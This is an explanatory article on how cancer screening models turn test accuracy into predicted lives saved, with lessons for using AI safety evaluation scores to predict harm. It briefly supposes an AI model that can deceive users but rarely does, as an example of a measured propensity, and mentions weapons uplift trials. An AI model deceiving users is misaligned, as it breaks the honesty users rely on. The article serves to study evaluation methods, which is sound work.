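# From test accuracy to lives saved: what cancer screening models show about using AI evaluation scores to predict harm

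## What do a cancer test and an AI safety evaluation measure, and what do we want to know?

Cancer screening is the testing of people who have no symptoms, in the hope of finding a cancer while treatment can still do some good. An AI safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, usually before release, that informs a judgement about the harm the model could do. In both cases the people running the test measure one thing and want to know about another. Screening researchers measure how well a scan or a blood test picks out people with cancer, and want to know how many fewer people will die. AI evaluators measure how a model answers questions or carries out tasks, and want to know what will happen once the public has it. Both inferences pass through a middle step:

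- test accuracy → stage at diagnosis → deaths from cancer
- test score → what happens in use → harm

A cancer's stage is how far it has spread when doctors diagnose it, from I (small and local) to IV (spread to distant organs). Stages III and IV count as late.

Neither step in the screening chain is guaranteed. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Screening Overview (PDQ®)*, an American reference for doctors, the test must find some cancers earlier than symptoms would have, and earlier treatment must improve the outcome for at least some patients. Even then, the proof that screening works is a fall in deaths. A Japanese programme that screened infants for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, found it in ten times as many infants as doctors did in unscreened populations, but deaths from the disease did not fall.

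Many estimates of what a new test would achieve still start from accuracy. *Modeling the Impact of Multicancer Early Detection Tests* (Mandrik, Whyte and colleagues, 2025) reviews models of multi-cancer early detection (MCED) tests, which look for signals of many cancers at once, usually in blood. The modellers had no trial results, so they used test accuracy to predict earlier diagnosis. Those who also predicted deaths used the stage-shift assumption, which is that a cancer found at an earlier stage because of screening has the same survival as one found at that stage without screening.

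### What accuracy covers

The most studied MCED test is Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports on PATHFINDER 2, a study that gave the test to people aged 50 or older with no suspicion of cancer and followed them for 12 months. The counts in the table were calculated from the study's published percentages.

| | Cancer diagnosed within 12 months | No cancer diagnosed | Total |
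|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 173 | 114 | 287 |
| Test negative | 267 | 31,453 | 31,720 |
| Total | 440 | 31,567 | 32,007 |

Sensitivity is the probability that someone with cancer tests positive (173 of 440, or 39.3%). Specificity is the probability that someone without cancer tests negative (31,453 of 31,567, or 99.64%). Positive predictive value is the probability that someone who tests positive has cancer (173 of 287, or 60.3%).

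Positive predictive value depends on how common cancer is among the people tested, as well as on the test. Suppose only 44 of the 32,007 people had cancer, a tenth as many, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The test would find about 17 cancers and raise about 115 false alarms, so the positive predictive value would drop to 13%.

The table doesn't record stage, so a stage IV cancer that would have caused symptoms the following week adds as much to sensitivity as a stage I cancer that would have taken years to cause them. The table also counts people as cancer-free if the test missed their cancer and it caused no symptoms for more than a year.

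### Why survival after diagnosis misleads

Comparing five-year survival rates with and without screening can mislead. These rates measure the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, and screening changes both when cancer is diagnosed and who is diagnosed.

Lead time is how much earlier a cancer is diagnosed through screening than through symptoms. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical group of patients who are diagnosed from symptoms at 67 and all die at 70. Their five-year survival is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60 and the patients still die at 70, five-year survival is 100%, even though nobody lives longer.

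Length bias occurs because cancers grow at different rates. A slow-growing cancer has a longer sojourn time, the period during which it is detectable but undiagnosed, so a scan on any given day is more likely to catch it. Suppose that 100 slow and 100 fast cancers become detectable each year, with sojourn times of four years and one year respectively. A perfect one-off scan will then find 400 slow cancers and 100 fast ones. Suppose also that five-year survival is 80% for slow cancers and 20% for fast ones, however they are found, and is counted from the date when symptoms would have appeared, to exclude lead time. Survival is then 50% among patients diagnosed through symptoms, half of whom have slow cancers, and 68% among patients diagnosed by the scan, even though earlier treatment has not improved survival for either type of cancer.

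Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which screening finds cancers that would otherwise never have come to light. In an example from Wegwarth and colleagues, 1,000 people have progressive cancer and 400 are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. Screening then adds 2,000 people whose cancers were never going to progress. All of them survive, so the survival rate rises to 80% (2,400 out of 3,000), even though the same 600 people have died. Real figures are usually less extreme. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* cites estimates that 19% of breast cancers and 20% to 50% of prostate cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed.

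These effects are large enough to obscure the link between survival and death rates in national statistics. For 20 major cancers in the United States between 1950 and 1996, the National Cancer Institute reports little correlation between changes in five-year survival and changes in death rates. Doctors often mistake higher survival for evidence that a test saves lives. Wegwarth and colleagues described two hypothetical tests to 412 American primary care doctors, using figures from prostate cancer for both. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and 69% of the doctors said they would definitely recommend it. Only 23% said the same of the other test, which cut deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, even though it was the only one with evidence of saving lives.

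### Deaths among everyone randomised

Screening trials avoid the problem by changing the denominator. Researchers randomly assign people to screening or usual care, wait, and then divide the number of deaths from the cancer in each group by the number of people assigned to that group, diagnosed or not. A patient who dies at 70 counts as one death whether the diagnosis came at 60 or at 67. Finding two thousand harmless cancers doesn't change the death rate, because they add no deaths and the people who have them were already in the denominator.

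Random assignment also controls for the fact that people who choose screening tend to look after themselves in other ways. The effect of these habits is large enough that American patients with some early-stage cancers outlive comparable people in the general population.

Screening's effects on mortality look small beside survival figures. In the National Lung Screening Trial, which compared low-dose CT scans with chest X-rays in heavy smokers, 1.3% of the CT group had died of lung cancer after about seven years, against 1.7% of the X-ray group. Detecting such a small difference takes a large, long trial. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) says that trials usually need tens or hundreds of thousands of participants and one to two decades of follow-up, by which time the test may be obsolete.

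Researchers are therefore drawn to surrogates, measures they use in place of the outcome that matters because they expect them to predict it. A surrogate need not matter to the patient in itself. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) reserves the formal term for measures that meet a much stricter standard and calls the others proxies. The leading candidate in screening is late-stage cancer, because researchers can count cases years before they can count deaths.

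### The share of late cancers and their number

A trial report can give late-stage cancer as a share of all cancers found or as late-stage incidence, the number of late-stage cancers per person screened or followed. Screening can lower the share without lowering the incidence, because it adds early cancers to the total.

That is roughly what happened in the Danish Lung Cancer Screening Trial, which assigned 4,104 current and former smokers either to five annual CT scans or to no screening. *Results of the Randomized Danish Lung Cancer Screening Trial* (Wille, Dirksen and colleagues, 2016) reports on them at least five years after the last scan. By then, doctors had diagnosed 100 lung cancers in the screened group, of which 54 (54%) were early, meaning stage I or II, and 53 in the control group, of which 10 (19%) were early.

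Rebolj and colleagues calculated that the share of cancers diagnosed at a late stage was 41% lower in the screened group (relative risk 0.59, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.77). The number of late-stage cancers was, if anything, slightly higher (1.12, 0.74 to 1.70). Deaths from lung cancer hardly differed (1.03, 0.66 to 1.61).

Within the late-stage group, however, the most advanced cancers, with the widest spread on every component of the staging system, numbered 8 with screening and 21 without. Wille and colleagues took this as a sign of a real shift in stage. The trial was also too small to rule out a one-third reduction in deaths, and the much larger American trial did find a benefit. The Danish figures are therefore weak evidence against CT screening, but they are good evidence that the share of late-stage cancers can fall a lot without any fall in their number.

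Researchers disagree about how many of the extra Danish cancers were overdiagnosed. Brodersen (2017), one of the trial's investigators, saw "a considerable degree of overdiagnosis" (*How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*). The review *Screening for lung cancer* pooled eight randomised trials with 84,660 participants and estimated, with low certainty, that about 7% of the cancers detected were overdiagnosed, compared with no screening. The problem may be worse outside trials. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis*, a study of Asian women, found that early-stage cancers rose more than sixfold after CT screening arrived, while late-stage cancers did not decline. It notes that the big trials biopsied small nodules only if they grew, a precaution that ordinary clinics may not take.

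The share has a more basic defect as a trial outcome, because screening itself changes its denominator, the number of cancers diagnosed. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, and a comparison stays fair as long as the denominator is everyone in each group at that point. Rebolj and colleagues advise against using the share as an outcome in screening trials, even a secondary one.

### Three things an AI evaluation can measure

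Some evaluations test what a model can do, such as solve a mathematics problem or find a flaw in software. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophers, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

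Other evaluations test a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A model may be able to deceive users but rarely do so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Code of Practice suggests taking propensities into account.

More of an ability is generally better, but either too much or too little of a tendency such as caution can spoil a task. Test items for tendencies therefore have a lower and an upper bound instead of a single level of difficulty, and researchers use a model's responses to estimate where it sits on the scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applied this approach to four tendencies, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Models with similar abilities but different tendencies performed differently, and in predictable ways. The outcome studied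 was success on test tasks, not conduct after release.

Both kinds of test examine the model by itself. Learning what happens when people use it requires observing them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) divides evaluation into three layers: the model alone, people interacting with it, and the effects on society and its institutions. For misinformation, testers can check whether a model produces false statements without involving any users. Finding out whether readers believe the statements requires studying people, and finding out whether trust in the news media declines requires studying a whole country, which may not be possible until the model is in wide use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises the scheme and describes results from the model alone as early indicators of possible harm, but insufficient evidence of actual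 harm. Anyone who uses such a result in place of a measurement of harm is using it as a surrogate.

The usual measurement in the middle layer is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers can estimate it with a randomised trial in which only one group gets the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Safety researchers usually worry that a model makes people more capable of causing harm, for instance with chemical or biological weapons. A trial can show how much better participants did with the model at the task they were set, but researchers need other evidence to estimate how many people elsewhere would try to cause such harm and how many would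 succeed.

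## How does a screening model turn test accuracy into lives saved?

The best-known estimates of what Galleri could achieve come from the interception model, which Earl Hubbell of GRAIL and colleagues published in 2021. The model starts with the cancers doctors already find in a population. It estimates how many the test would have found at an earlier stage and, from that, how many more patients would have survived. A cancer counts as intercepted if the test finds it before symptoms or existing screening do.

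Two later papers reuse the model and explain how it works. *Modelled mortality benefits of multi-cancer early detection screening in England* (Sasieni, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to English data. *Assessment of the impact of multi-cancer early detection test screening intervals* (Rous, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare annual testing with testing every two years. GRAIL has an interest in all three papers. Its employee Hubbell is an author of each, a second employee is among the six authors of the 2023 paper, and the company funded the analysis in the 2025 paper.

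### Working back from today's diagnoses

Rous and colleagues started with cancer records from SEER, a US government programme, which gave them the number of cancers at each stage and how long the patients lived. The records cover people aged 50 to 79 diagnosed with cancer between 2006 and 2015, in regions with 28% of the US population. In a year, doctors diagnose 409 late-stage cancers per 100,000 people in this age group. Of those 100,000 people, 392 are diagnosed with cancer that year, at any stage, and die of it within five years. These figures are for usual care, which includes existing screening, such as mammograms, and diagnosis from symptoms.

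The modellers then work backwards from each diagnosis. In the main version of the model, every cancer passes through stages I to IV in order, so a cancer diagnosed at stage IV was once at stage I. Its sojourn time in each stage determines how long ago that was.

Nobody has good data on sojourn times. Doctors usually treat a cancer soon after finding it, so they don't see how long it would have taken to spread, and patients who go without treatment are often too frail or ill to be typical. Hubbell and colleagues therefore ran the model with several sets of expert estimates. The average time in stage I is two to four years in the "fast" scenario, depending on the type of cancer, and one to two years in the "fast aggressive" scenario. Later stages are shorter in both.

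Cancers of the same type also vary in how long they stay in a stage, and the model represents this with an exponential distribution. If the average time in a stage is m years, the probability that a cancer is still in that stage t years after entering it is e^(−t/m). With an average of two years in stage I, 61% of cancers are still at that stage after one year and 37% after two.

The average time also determines how many undiagnosed cancers a test could find. Suppose 100 people a year are diagnosed with stage IV cancer, and their cancers spent an average of two years at stage I. At any moment, about 200 people have a stage I cancer that will later be diagnosed at stage IV. If the average were four years, there would be about 400.

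The first round of screening can find cancers from this whole backlog. In the English model, testing and usual care together find between 2,150 and 3,768 cancers per 100,000 people in the first round, depending on the sojourn times. They find 1,192 in each later round, because the test has cleared the backlog and only newly detectable cancers remain. The later rounds are a better guide to what a permanent programme would achieve each year, so the modellers take their main results from them.

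### Which cancers the test catches

To catch a cancer at stage I, a test has to take place while the cancer is still at stage I. A cancer can enter the stage at any point between two tests, so the wait for the next test is equally likely to be any length up to the full interval. Averaging over these waits gives the probability that a test takes place in time:

(m / T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

Here m is the average time in the stage and T is the interval between tests, both in years. The formula gives these results:

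| Average time in the stage | Annual test | Test every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 43% |
| 2 years | 79% | 63% |
| 4 years | 88% | 79% |

The interval between tests therefore matters most for fast-growing cancers. In the "fast" scenario, Rous and colleagues estimate that annual testing would cut late-stage diagnoses across all cancers by 49%, and testing every two years would cut them by 39%.

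The cancer must also be detectable. Galleri detects fragments of DNA that tumours release into the blood, and some tumours release too little to detect. The modellers took sensitivity at each stage from a case-control study, in which researchers tested blood from people known to have cancer and people not known to have it. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Multicancer Early Detection Test in the US* (2024), which builds on the same kind of model, lists some of these values. For lung cancer, sensitivity is 22% at stage I, 80% at stage II, 91% at stage III and 95% at stage IV. For pancreatic cancer, it is 61% at stages I and II, 86% at stage III and 96% at stage IV.

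Rous and colleagues treat detectability as a property of the tumour. They assume that a cancer that releases too little DNA to detect at one stage won't release enough until it reaches the next, and that once a cancer releases enough, it continues to. Under these assumptions, a sensitivity of 22% for stage I lung cancer means that the test can find 22% of lung cancers at that stage and will miss the other 78%, however often people take it.

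A screening model multiplies the share of cancers that become detectable at each stage by the chance that a test takes place before they progress to the next. For example, lung cancers that would otherwise reach stage IV before diagnosis might spend an average of two years at stage I and one year at stage II. An annual test would then catch 79% of the 22% that are detectable at stage I, or about 17% of the total. Another 58% become detectable on reaching stage II, and the test would catch 63% of those, or about 37% of the total. It would also catch some of the cancers that were detectable at stage I but progressed before the next test. More than half of these cancers would therefore be diagnosed at an early stage instead of stage IV, even though the test misses most lung cancers at stage I.

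This whole step depends on whether the sensitivity figures from the case-control study also apply outside it. Sensitivity across all cancers and stages was 51.5% in that study but 39.3% in PATHFINDER 2, which tested people with no suspicion of cancer.

### Giving each cancer the survival of its new stage

At this point the model has a list of cancers that the test would find at an earlier stage. To estimate deaths, the modellers use the stage-shift assumption, which gives each cancer the risk of death for the stage at which the test finds it, rather than the stage at which doctors would otherwise have diagnosed it. Sasieni and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer that would have been diagnosed at stage IV. If the test finds it at stage II, the model gives it the survival of a stage II breast cancer.

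As a formula, the calculation is:

deaths averted = sum of [cancers moved from stage s to stage r × (survival at r − survival at s)]

The sum runs over every cancer type, every original stage s and every earlier stage r. Survival is the share of patients who don't die of the cancer within five years.

Suppose doctors would diagnose 100 people at stage IV without screening. Five-year survival at that stage is 10%, so 90 of them would die within five years. The test catches 40 of the 100 at stage II, where five-year survival is 60%. The model then predicts 40 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 20 fewer deaths, which reduces the total by 22%, from 90 to 70.

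Both survival rates in this example could come from a registry, but the 20 lives saved also depend on an assumption. The 60% rate describes people whose cancers doctors now find at stage II, perhaps because a lump was easy to feel or the tumour grew slowly. The model assumes that the 40 people in the example would survive at the same rate if treated at stage II, even though their cancers, without the test, would have gone unnoticed until they had spread to distant organs.

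#### When the five years begin

The modellers make a second assumption to avoid counting lead time as extra life. Suppose the test finds a cancer when the patient is 60, and doctors would otherwise have found it at 63. In the English model, the patient cannot die of the cancer before 63, and the five-year count of deaths starts at 63 with or without the test. The three years of lead time therefore add nothing to the estimated benefit.

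This rule deals with the problem in Wegwarth and colleagues' example, where finding the cancers at 60 instead of 67 did not stop the patients from dying at 70, but it doesn't protect against a wrong stage-shift assumption. If the earlier diagnosis moved those patients from stage IV to stage II, the model would give them stage II survival from age 67 and wrongly predict that some would still be alive at 72.

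The rule also favors screening slightly. Registries measure stage II survival from the date of diagnosis, and some patients die in the first three years. The model postpones those deaths until after age 63. Sasieni and colleagues chose this approach so that early detection could never appear to kill someone before the cancer would have caused symptoms.

#### Where the assumption comes from

Statisticians used shifts in stage to estimate the benefit of screening long before there were blood tests for cancer. They did so in early analyses of the Health Insurance Plan trial, which began testing breast screening in New York in the 1960s. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Learn About the HIP Breast Cancer Screening Trial*, analyses 5, 7 and 18 years after randomisation found that screening reduced deaths, mostly among participants over 50. Those statisticians could compare their stage-based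 estimates with the deaths in the trial, but the interception model uses the same reasoning to predict deaths before anyone has counted them.

Breast cancer data have since allowed a more direct check of the stage-shift assumption. Amy Tickle of King's College London and colleagues analysed the records of 817,218 Danish women, of whom 32,827 had breast cancer. HealthDay's *Improved survival seen for stage IV breast cancer detected via screening* (2026) reports that survival at stages I to III was nearly the same whether screening or symptoms had led to the diagnosis. The assumption implies this result, although mammograms may detect different tumours than a blood test would.

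At stage IV, however, the difference in survival reached 40%. Lead time or length bias could explain part of that gap. If part of it is real, screening helps some patients without changing their stage, and the interception model leaves out that benefit. Sasieni and colleagues also note that finding a smaller tumour within the same stage can improve a patient's chances, but their model counts only moves between stages. The stage-shift assumption could therefore make an estimate too low as well as too high.

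### What the models predict

The table shows the whole calculation, using Rous and colleagues' results for annual testing in the "fast" scenario, per 100,000 people a year. The deaths included are those within five years of the date when doctors would have diagnosed the cancer without the test.

| Stage at diagnosis | Diagnoses, usual care | Diagnoses, with annual test | Deaths, usual care | Deaths, with annual test |
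|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 338 | 464 | 36 | 67 |
| II | 330 | 403 | 40 | 71 |
| III | 173 | 126 | 77 | 55 |
| IV | 236 | 85 | 187 | 63 |
| Total | 1,077 | 1,078 | 340 | 256 |

The total number of cancers stays the same, apart from rounding, because the model moves cancers between stages and doesn't add any. It therefore includes no overdiagnosis. Deaths fall by 84, or 21% of the 392 deaths under usual care. Those 392 include 52 deaths that the test doesn't affect, from cancers outside the four rows.

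Deaths among people with stage I and II cancers rise proportionally more than diagnoses do. The share of stage II patients who die within five years goes from 12% under usual care to 18% with the test, because the cancers that the test moves to earlier stages are deadlier types on average. The model assigns survival rates by type as well as stage, so a pancreatic cancer that moves from stage IV to stage II gets the survival rate of stage II pancreatic cancer, which is much lower than that of stage II breast cancer. Applying the average death rate for each stage under usual care to the new numbers of diagnoses would give about 118 fewer deaths instead of 84.

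Hubbell and colleagues' original results are similar. As Sasieni and colleagues summarise them, the model predicted 177 to 220 fewer late-stage diagnoses out of 409 per 100,000 people, a fall of 43% to 54%. It also predicted 74 to 91 fewer deaths within five years out of 393, a fall of 19% to 23%.

Other papers often quote larger numbers from the same work. *Artificial Intelligence in cancer epigenomics*, a 2025 review, says that the test could intercept 485 cancers per 100,000 people a year, cut late-stage incidence by 78% and cut five-year cancer mortality by 39%. Those two percentages apply only to people whose cancers the test catches. Across all cancer patients, the fall in mortality is 26%, or 104 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. That is still above the range of 74 to 91, and is probably the model's upper limit, which assumes that no detectable cancer goes undetected between tests.

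#### The estimate for England

Sasieni and colleagues replaced the American data with English registry records from 2013 to 2018. They also relaxed the stage-shift assumption. Tumours that release DNA into the blood may be more dangerous than other tumours at the same stage, so patients whose cancers the test catches may do worse than the registry average. They therefore ran versions in which detectable cancers carried one, two or three times the risk of death of undetectable cancers of the same type and stage. In each version, they adjusted both groups so that average survival still matched the registry.

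In repeat rounds of annual screening, the model predicts 40% to 49% fewer late-stage diagnoses and 17% to 24% fewer cancer deaths within five years. Per 100,000 people screened, that is 201 to 248 fewer late-stage diagnoses and 74 to 107 fewer deaths. The smallest reduction in deaths comes from assuming the fastest growth and a threefold risk, and the largest from assuming the slowest growth and no extra risk. Over a full programme of annual tests from age 50 to 79, even the least favourable version of the model predicts 1,787 fewer deaths per 100,000 people who enter the programme.

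These are the corrected figures. In *Correction*, Sasieni, Smittenaar and colleagues (2024) reported errors in the model's code and replaced the four main tables. They said the paper's conclusions did not change.

Diagnosing cancer at an earlier stage saves many more lives for some types than for others, as the formula implies. In the version with a threefold risk, the test prevents 47 late-stage diagnoses of bowel cancer per 100,000 people and 25 deaths from it. For pancreatic cancer, it prevents 14 late-stage diagnoses but only 3 deaths, because patients with early pancreatic cancer also tend to die of it. Lung cancer is in between, with 64 fewer late-stage diagnoses and 18 fewer deaths. Two tests that prevent the same total number of late-stage diagnoses could therefore save very different numbers of lives.

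All these estimates assume that everyone takes each test on time and that everyone with a positive result gets a prompt diagnosis. Rous and colleagues also assume that follow-up tests are always right, and they call their estimates of deaths averted "upper bounds". They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether a fall in late-stage cancers would reduce deaths. The first large test of the predicted fall in late-stage cancers has since found no fall after three annual rounds of screening (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*).

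### From survival to a price

Insurers and health services also want to know how much a test is worth. *Drivers of Value-Based Price (VBP) for a Multi-Cancer Early Detection (MCED) Test*, by Tafazzoli, Ramsey and colleagues, extended the modelling to price a test for the United States. The researchers came from GRAIL, the consultancy Evidera, the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center and the University of Michigan. In the full version of the model, published in 2022, they estimated a justified price of $1,196 per test.

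The model measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health as less. Finding a cancer at an earlier stage adds QALYs in the model because patients live longer and because life with early cancer is usually better than life with advanced cancer. It also saves money, since early cancers are generally cheaper to treat. The justified price, or value-based price, is the highest price at which each extra QALY costs no more than the payer is willing to spend.

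*Cost-Effectiveness of a Multicancer Early Detection Test in the US* updates this model and gives enough detail to follow the arithmetic. It assumes that 100,000 people start annual testing at 50 and continue until 79, that 90% of them take the test each year, and that each test costs $949.

1. The test moves 7,200 cancers to an earlier stage.
2. Each patient whose cancer moves gains 3.83 QALYs on average, and treatment costs $152,270 less.
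3. Spread over all 100,000 people, that is about 0.28 QALYs and $11,000 in savings per person.
4. The model discounts future costs and benefits by 3% a year, because most of them lie decades ahead. This roughly halves both figures, to 0.14 QALYs and $5,241.
5. Screening adds $14,036 per person. After the savings on treatment and some smaller costs, such as following up false alarms, the net cost is $9,163 per person.
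6. Dividing the net cost by the QALYs gained, before rounding, gives $66,048 per QALY.

A payer can find a justified price for a test by working backward from the amount it is willing to spend per QALY. The model's results at two prices imply that each extra dollar in the test's price adds about $107 to the cost per QALY. A payer willing to spend $100,000 per QALY could therefore accept a price of about $1,270, close to the $1,196 in the earlier model.

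Every QALY in this calculation depends on the second step. The 3.83 QALYs come from historical survival at each stage and the assumption that a patient's survival changes when the stage at diagnosis does, not from measurements of patients who took the test. The modellers checked the size of the gain against other models, including ones behind official American advice on screening. Their model gives 3.87 extra years of life for each lung cancer that moves to an earlier stage, while four models of CT screening give an average of 4.94 for each lung cancer detected. For bowel cancer, their figure of 6.73 years is within the range of 6.6 to 10 years that three other models give for each cancer avoided. These comparisons are approximate, since preventing a cancer is not the same as finding it earlier. They suggest that the gain per patient is plausible if a blood test works as well as established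 screening, but they don't show that it works that well.

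## What uncertainty do the screening models leave out?

Anyone deciding whether to pay for a cancer test needs to know how wrong a prediction such as "84 fewer deaths per 100,000 people" could be. NHS England funded a review by Mandrik and colleagues, who examined how modellers had handled this uncertainty in five MCED models. GRAIL funded four of them, all versions of the interception model. The fifth, by Lange and colleagues, was independent and predicted late-stage cancers but not deaths. For comparison, the reviewers added four models of other screening tests, two of them by members of their own team.

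| Test modelled | Predicts deaths from stage? | Uses data from screening? | Analyses uncertainty about how cancers progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galleri (four models) | Yes | No | No |
| Hypothetical MCED test | No | No | Partly |
| Urine test for bladder and kidney cancer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Abdominal CT scan for ten cancers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blood test for ovarian cancer | Yes | No | No |
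| CT scan for lung cancer | No | Yes | Yes |

All seven models that predict deaths use the stage-shift assumption, including the reviewers' own. No model has a "yes" in all three columns.

The Galleri models also simplify how cancers grow. They assume that all tumours of the same cancer type have the same average sojourn time in a given stage, and that how quickly a tumour passes through one stage doesn't affect how quickly it passes through the next. In the older ovarian cancer model, which GRAIL's modellers cite in support of theirs, tumours that pass quickly through one stage tend to pass quickly through the next.

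Tumours progress at different speeds, so a model that uses only the average time in a stage can overestimate how often a test comes in time, even if that average is right. Suppose tumours spend an average of two years in a stage, but half of them average three and a half years and the other half six months. By the formula given earlier, an annual test would come in time for 87% of the slow tumours and 43% of the fast ones, or 65% overall. Applying the two-year average to every tumour would give 79%. The fast tumours, which the test would miss more often, may also be the most likely to kill.

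Sasieni and colleagues tried a version in which some aggressive cancers jump straight from stage I to stage IV, and found that this could reduce the benefit. In the earlier lung cancer example, an annual test caught more than half of the cancers early, mainly because many became detectable at stage II. Cancers that skip stage II have to be caught at stage I, when only 22% are detectable. If they stay at stage I for an average of six months, an annual test catches 43% of that 22%, or just under 10% of the cancers that skip stage II.

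### Scenarios and random draws

Scenario analysis is one of two ways modellers usually explore uncertainty. They rerun the model with a few alternative sets of inputs, such as fast and slow tumour growth, to see how much the result changes. But as *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* points out, this usually gives no formal indication of how plausible each scenario is.

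None of the four Galleri models in the review had a probabilistic analysis. In this kind of analysis, modellers give each uncertain input a range of possible values and a probability for each value. They then run the model repeatedly, often thousands of times, drawing a new value for every input each time. The spread of results shows how uncertain the prediction is, provided that the ranges are right and nothing important has been left out. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, wants its committees to base their preferred estimates on probabilistic analysis when possible.

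In the invented example from the previous section, the test moves 40 cancers from stage IV to stage II, which raises survival from 10% to 60% and averts 20 deaths. If the number of cancers moved could be anywhere from 30 to 50, and stage II survival anywhere from 57% to 63%, every run of the model will give a result between about 14 and 27 deaths averted.

That range is too narrow. Survival at stage II has a small margin of error because cancer registries hold records on thousands of patients. But the margin covers only uncertainty about how long today's stage II patients live, not whether patients whose cancers the test catches would live as long. The second is structural uncertainty, which concerns the model's assumptions rather than the numbers put into it. Scenarios and random draws capture it only if the modellers vary the assumption itself.

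*Cost-Effectiveness of a Multicancer Early Detection Test in the US*, the GRAIL-funded extension described earlier, includes a probabilistic analysis with 1,000 runs. The runs varied the test's sensitivity, several costs and the effect of a diagnosis on quality of life, but held sojourn times and survival fixed. The highest result was $91,092 per QALY, compared with $66,048 in the main analysis.

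In separate scenarios, the modellers made cancers that shed DNA into the blood deadlier than other cancers of the same type and stage. Tripling the risk of death raised the cost to $106,962 per QALY, or $115,995 if tumours also grew fast. A payer with a limit of $100,000 per QALY would accept the test based on any of the 1,000 runs but reject it in either scenario.

The modellers describe such scenarios as extreme and note that the results stay below $150,000 per QALY, another common limit. With 1.5 times the risk, for which they cite a four-year study of patient outcomes, the cost was $77,781 per QALY, or $86,506 with fast growth. Even so, the probabilistic analysis left out two of the most important uncertainties, sojourn time and the difference in survival. When the modellers varied one input at a time, sojourn time was among the most influential, and the difference in survival affected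 cost-effectiveness more than any other clinical uncertainty they examined.

### Turning the assumption into a number

Modellers can include the stage-shift assumption in a probabilistic analysis by making it adjustable. Let k be the fraction of the expected gain in survival that patients really get from an earlier diagnosis. In the invented example, the calculation becomes:

deaths averted = cancers caught × k × (survival at stage II − survival at stage IV)

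The stage-shift assumption sets k, the share of the survival difference between stages that patients gain from earlier diagnosis, at 1. If k is 0, earlier diagnosis doesn't help. k could also be above 1, for instance if the test finds tumours that are small for their stage. If k is 0.5, the 40 patients survive at a rate of 35%, halfway between the rates for stages IV and II, and the test averts 10 deaths instead of 20. If k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the range of results widens from 14 to 27 deaths averted to 0 to 27, and the average falls to 10.

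Without trial data on deaths, any probabilities given to k would be guesses, but setting k at 1 is also a guess, and the modellers already rely on expert opinion for sojourn times. NICE allows modellers to assign probabilities to alternative assumptions if they explain how they chose them. It also says that uncertainty about an input is generally no reason to exclude it from a probabilistic analysis.

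Modellers can also avoid assigning probabilities by finding a switching value, the point at which a different input would change the decision. For Galleri, the company-funded model predicts a net cost of $9,163 and a gain of about 0.139 QALYs per person. At a limit of $100,000 per QALY, that cost is justified only if the gain is at least 0.092 QALYs. If the real gain were more than about a third smaller than predicted, the test would be too expensive at $949, even if it saved as much on treatment as the model predicts. A payer can then ask whether the evidence rules out a shortfall that large.

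### Cancers that are deadlier than their stage suggests

Mandrik and colleagues state in the abstract of their review that none of the MCED modelling studies examined uncertainty in the stage-shift assumption. That is slightly too strong, because in the body of the review they credit Sasieni and colleagues with scenarios in which patients benefit less from an earlier diagnosis. The table gives Sasieni and colleagues' corrected predictions of deaths averted within five years, per 100,000 people, in repeat rounds of annual testing.

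| Risk of death from DNA-shedding cancers, compared with others at the same stage | Slow growth | Medium growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 107 | 99 | 87 |
| Double | 96 | 90 | 79 |
| Triple | 90 | 84 | 74 |

Tripling the risk cuts the predicted benefit by about 15%, whichever growth rate applies. Sasieni and colleagues concluded that their estimates were robust.

There is good reason to think that such cancers are deadlier. One study they cite found that lung cancers that shed DNA were more likely to have already spread in amounts too small for scans to show, so a cancer recorded as stage I may be more advanced than it looks. But they also cite evidence that about 40% of patients with DNA-shedding lung cancers at stages I to III remained free of recurrence for up to five years after treatment, so these cancers can sometimes be cured.

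The threefold risk has a modest effect partly because average survival at each stage still has to match the registry. Suppose 60% of patients survive stage II of some cancer, and the test can detect 80% of tumours at that stage. If detectable tumours carry three times the risk, about 55% of patients with them survive, compared with 82% of the others. Most patients have detectable tumours, so their survival can't be far from the average. If the test could detect only half of the tumours, 44% of patients with detectable ones would survive.

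These scenarios also keep a version of the stage-shift assumption. They assume that a DNA-shedding cancer found at stage II instead of stage IV has the same survival as the DNA-shedding cancers that doctors already find at stage II. A tumour that would have caused no symptoms until stage IV could be more dangerous than those cancers. The 15% reduction therefore estimates the effect of only one way the assumption could fail, and the true shortfall could be larger.

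#### Tumour subtypes

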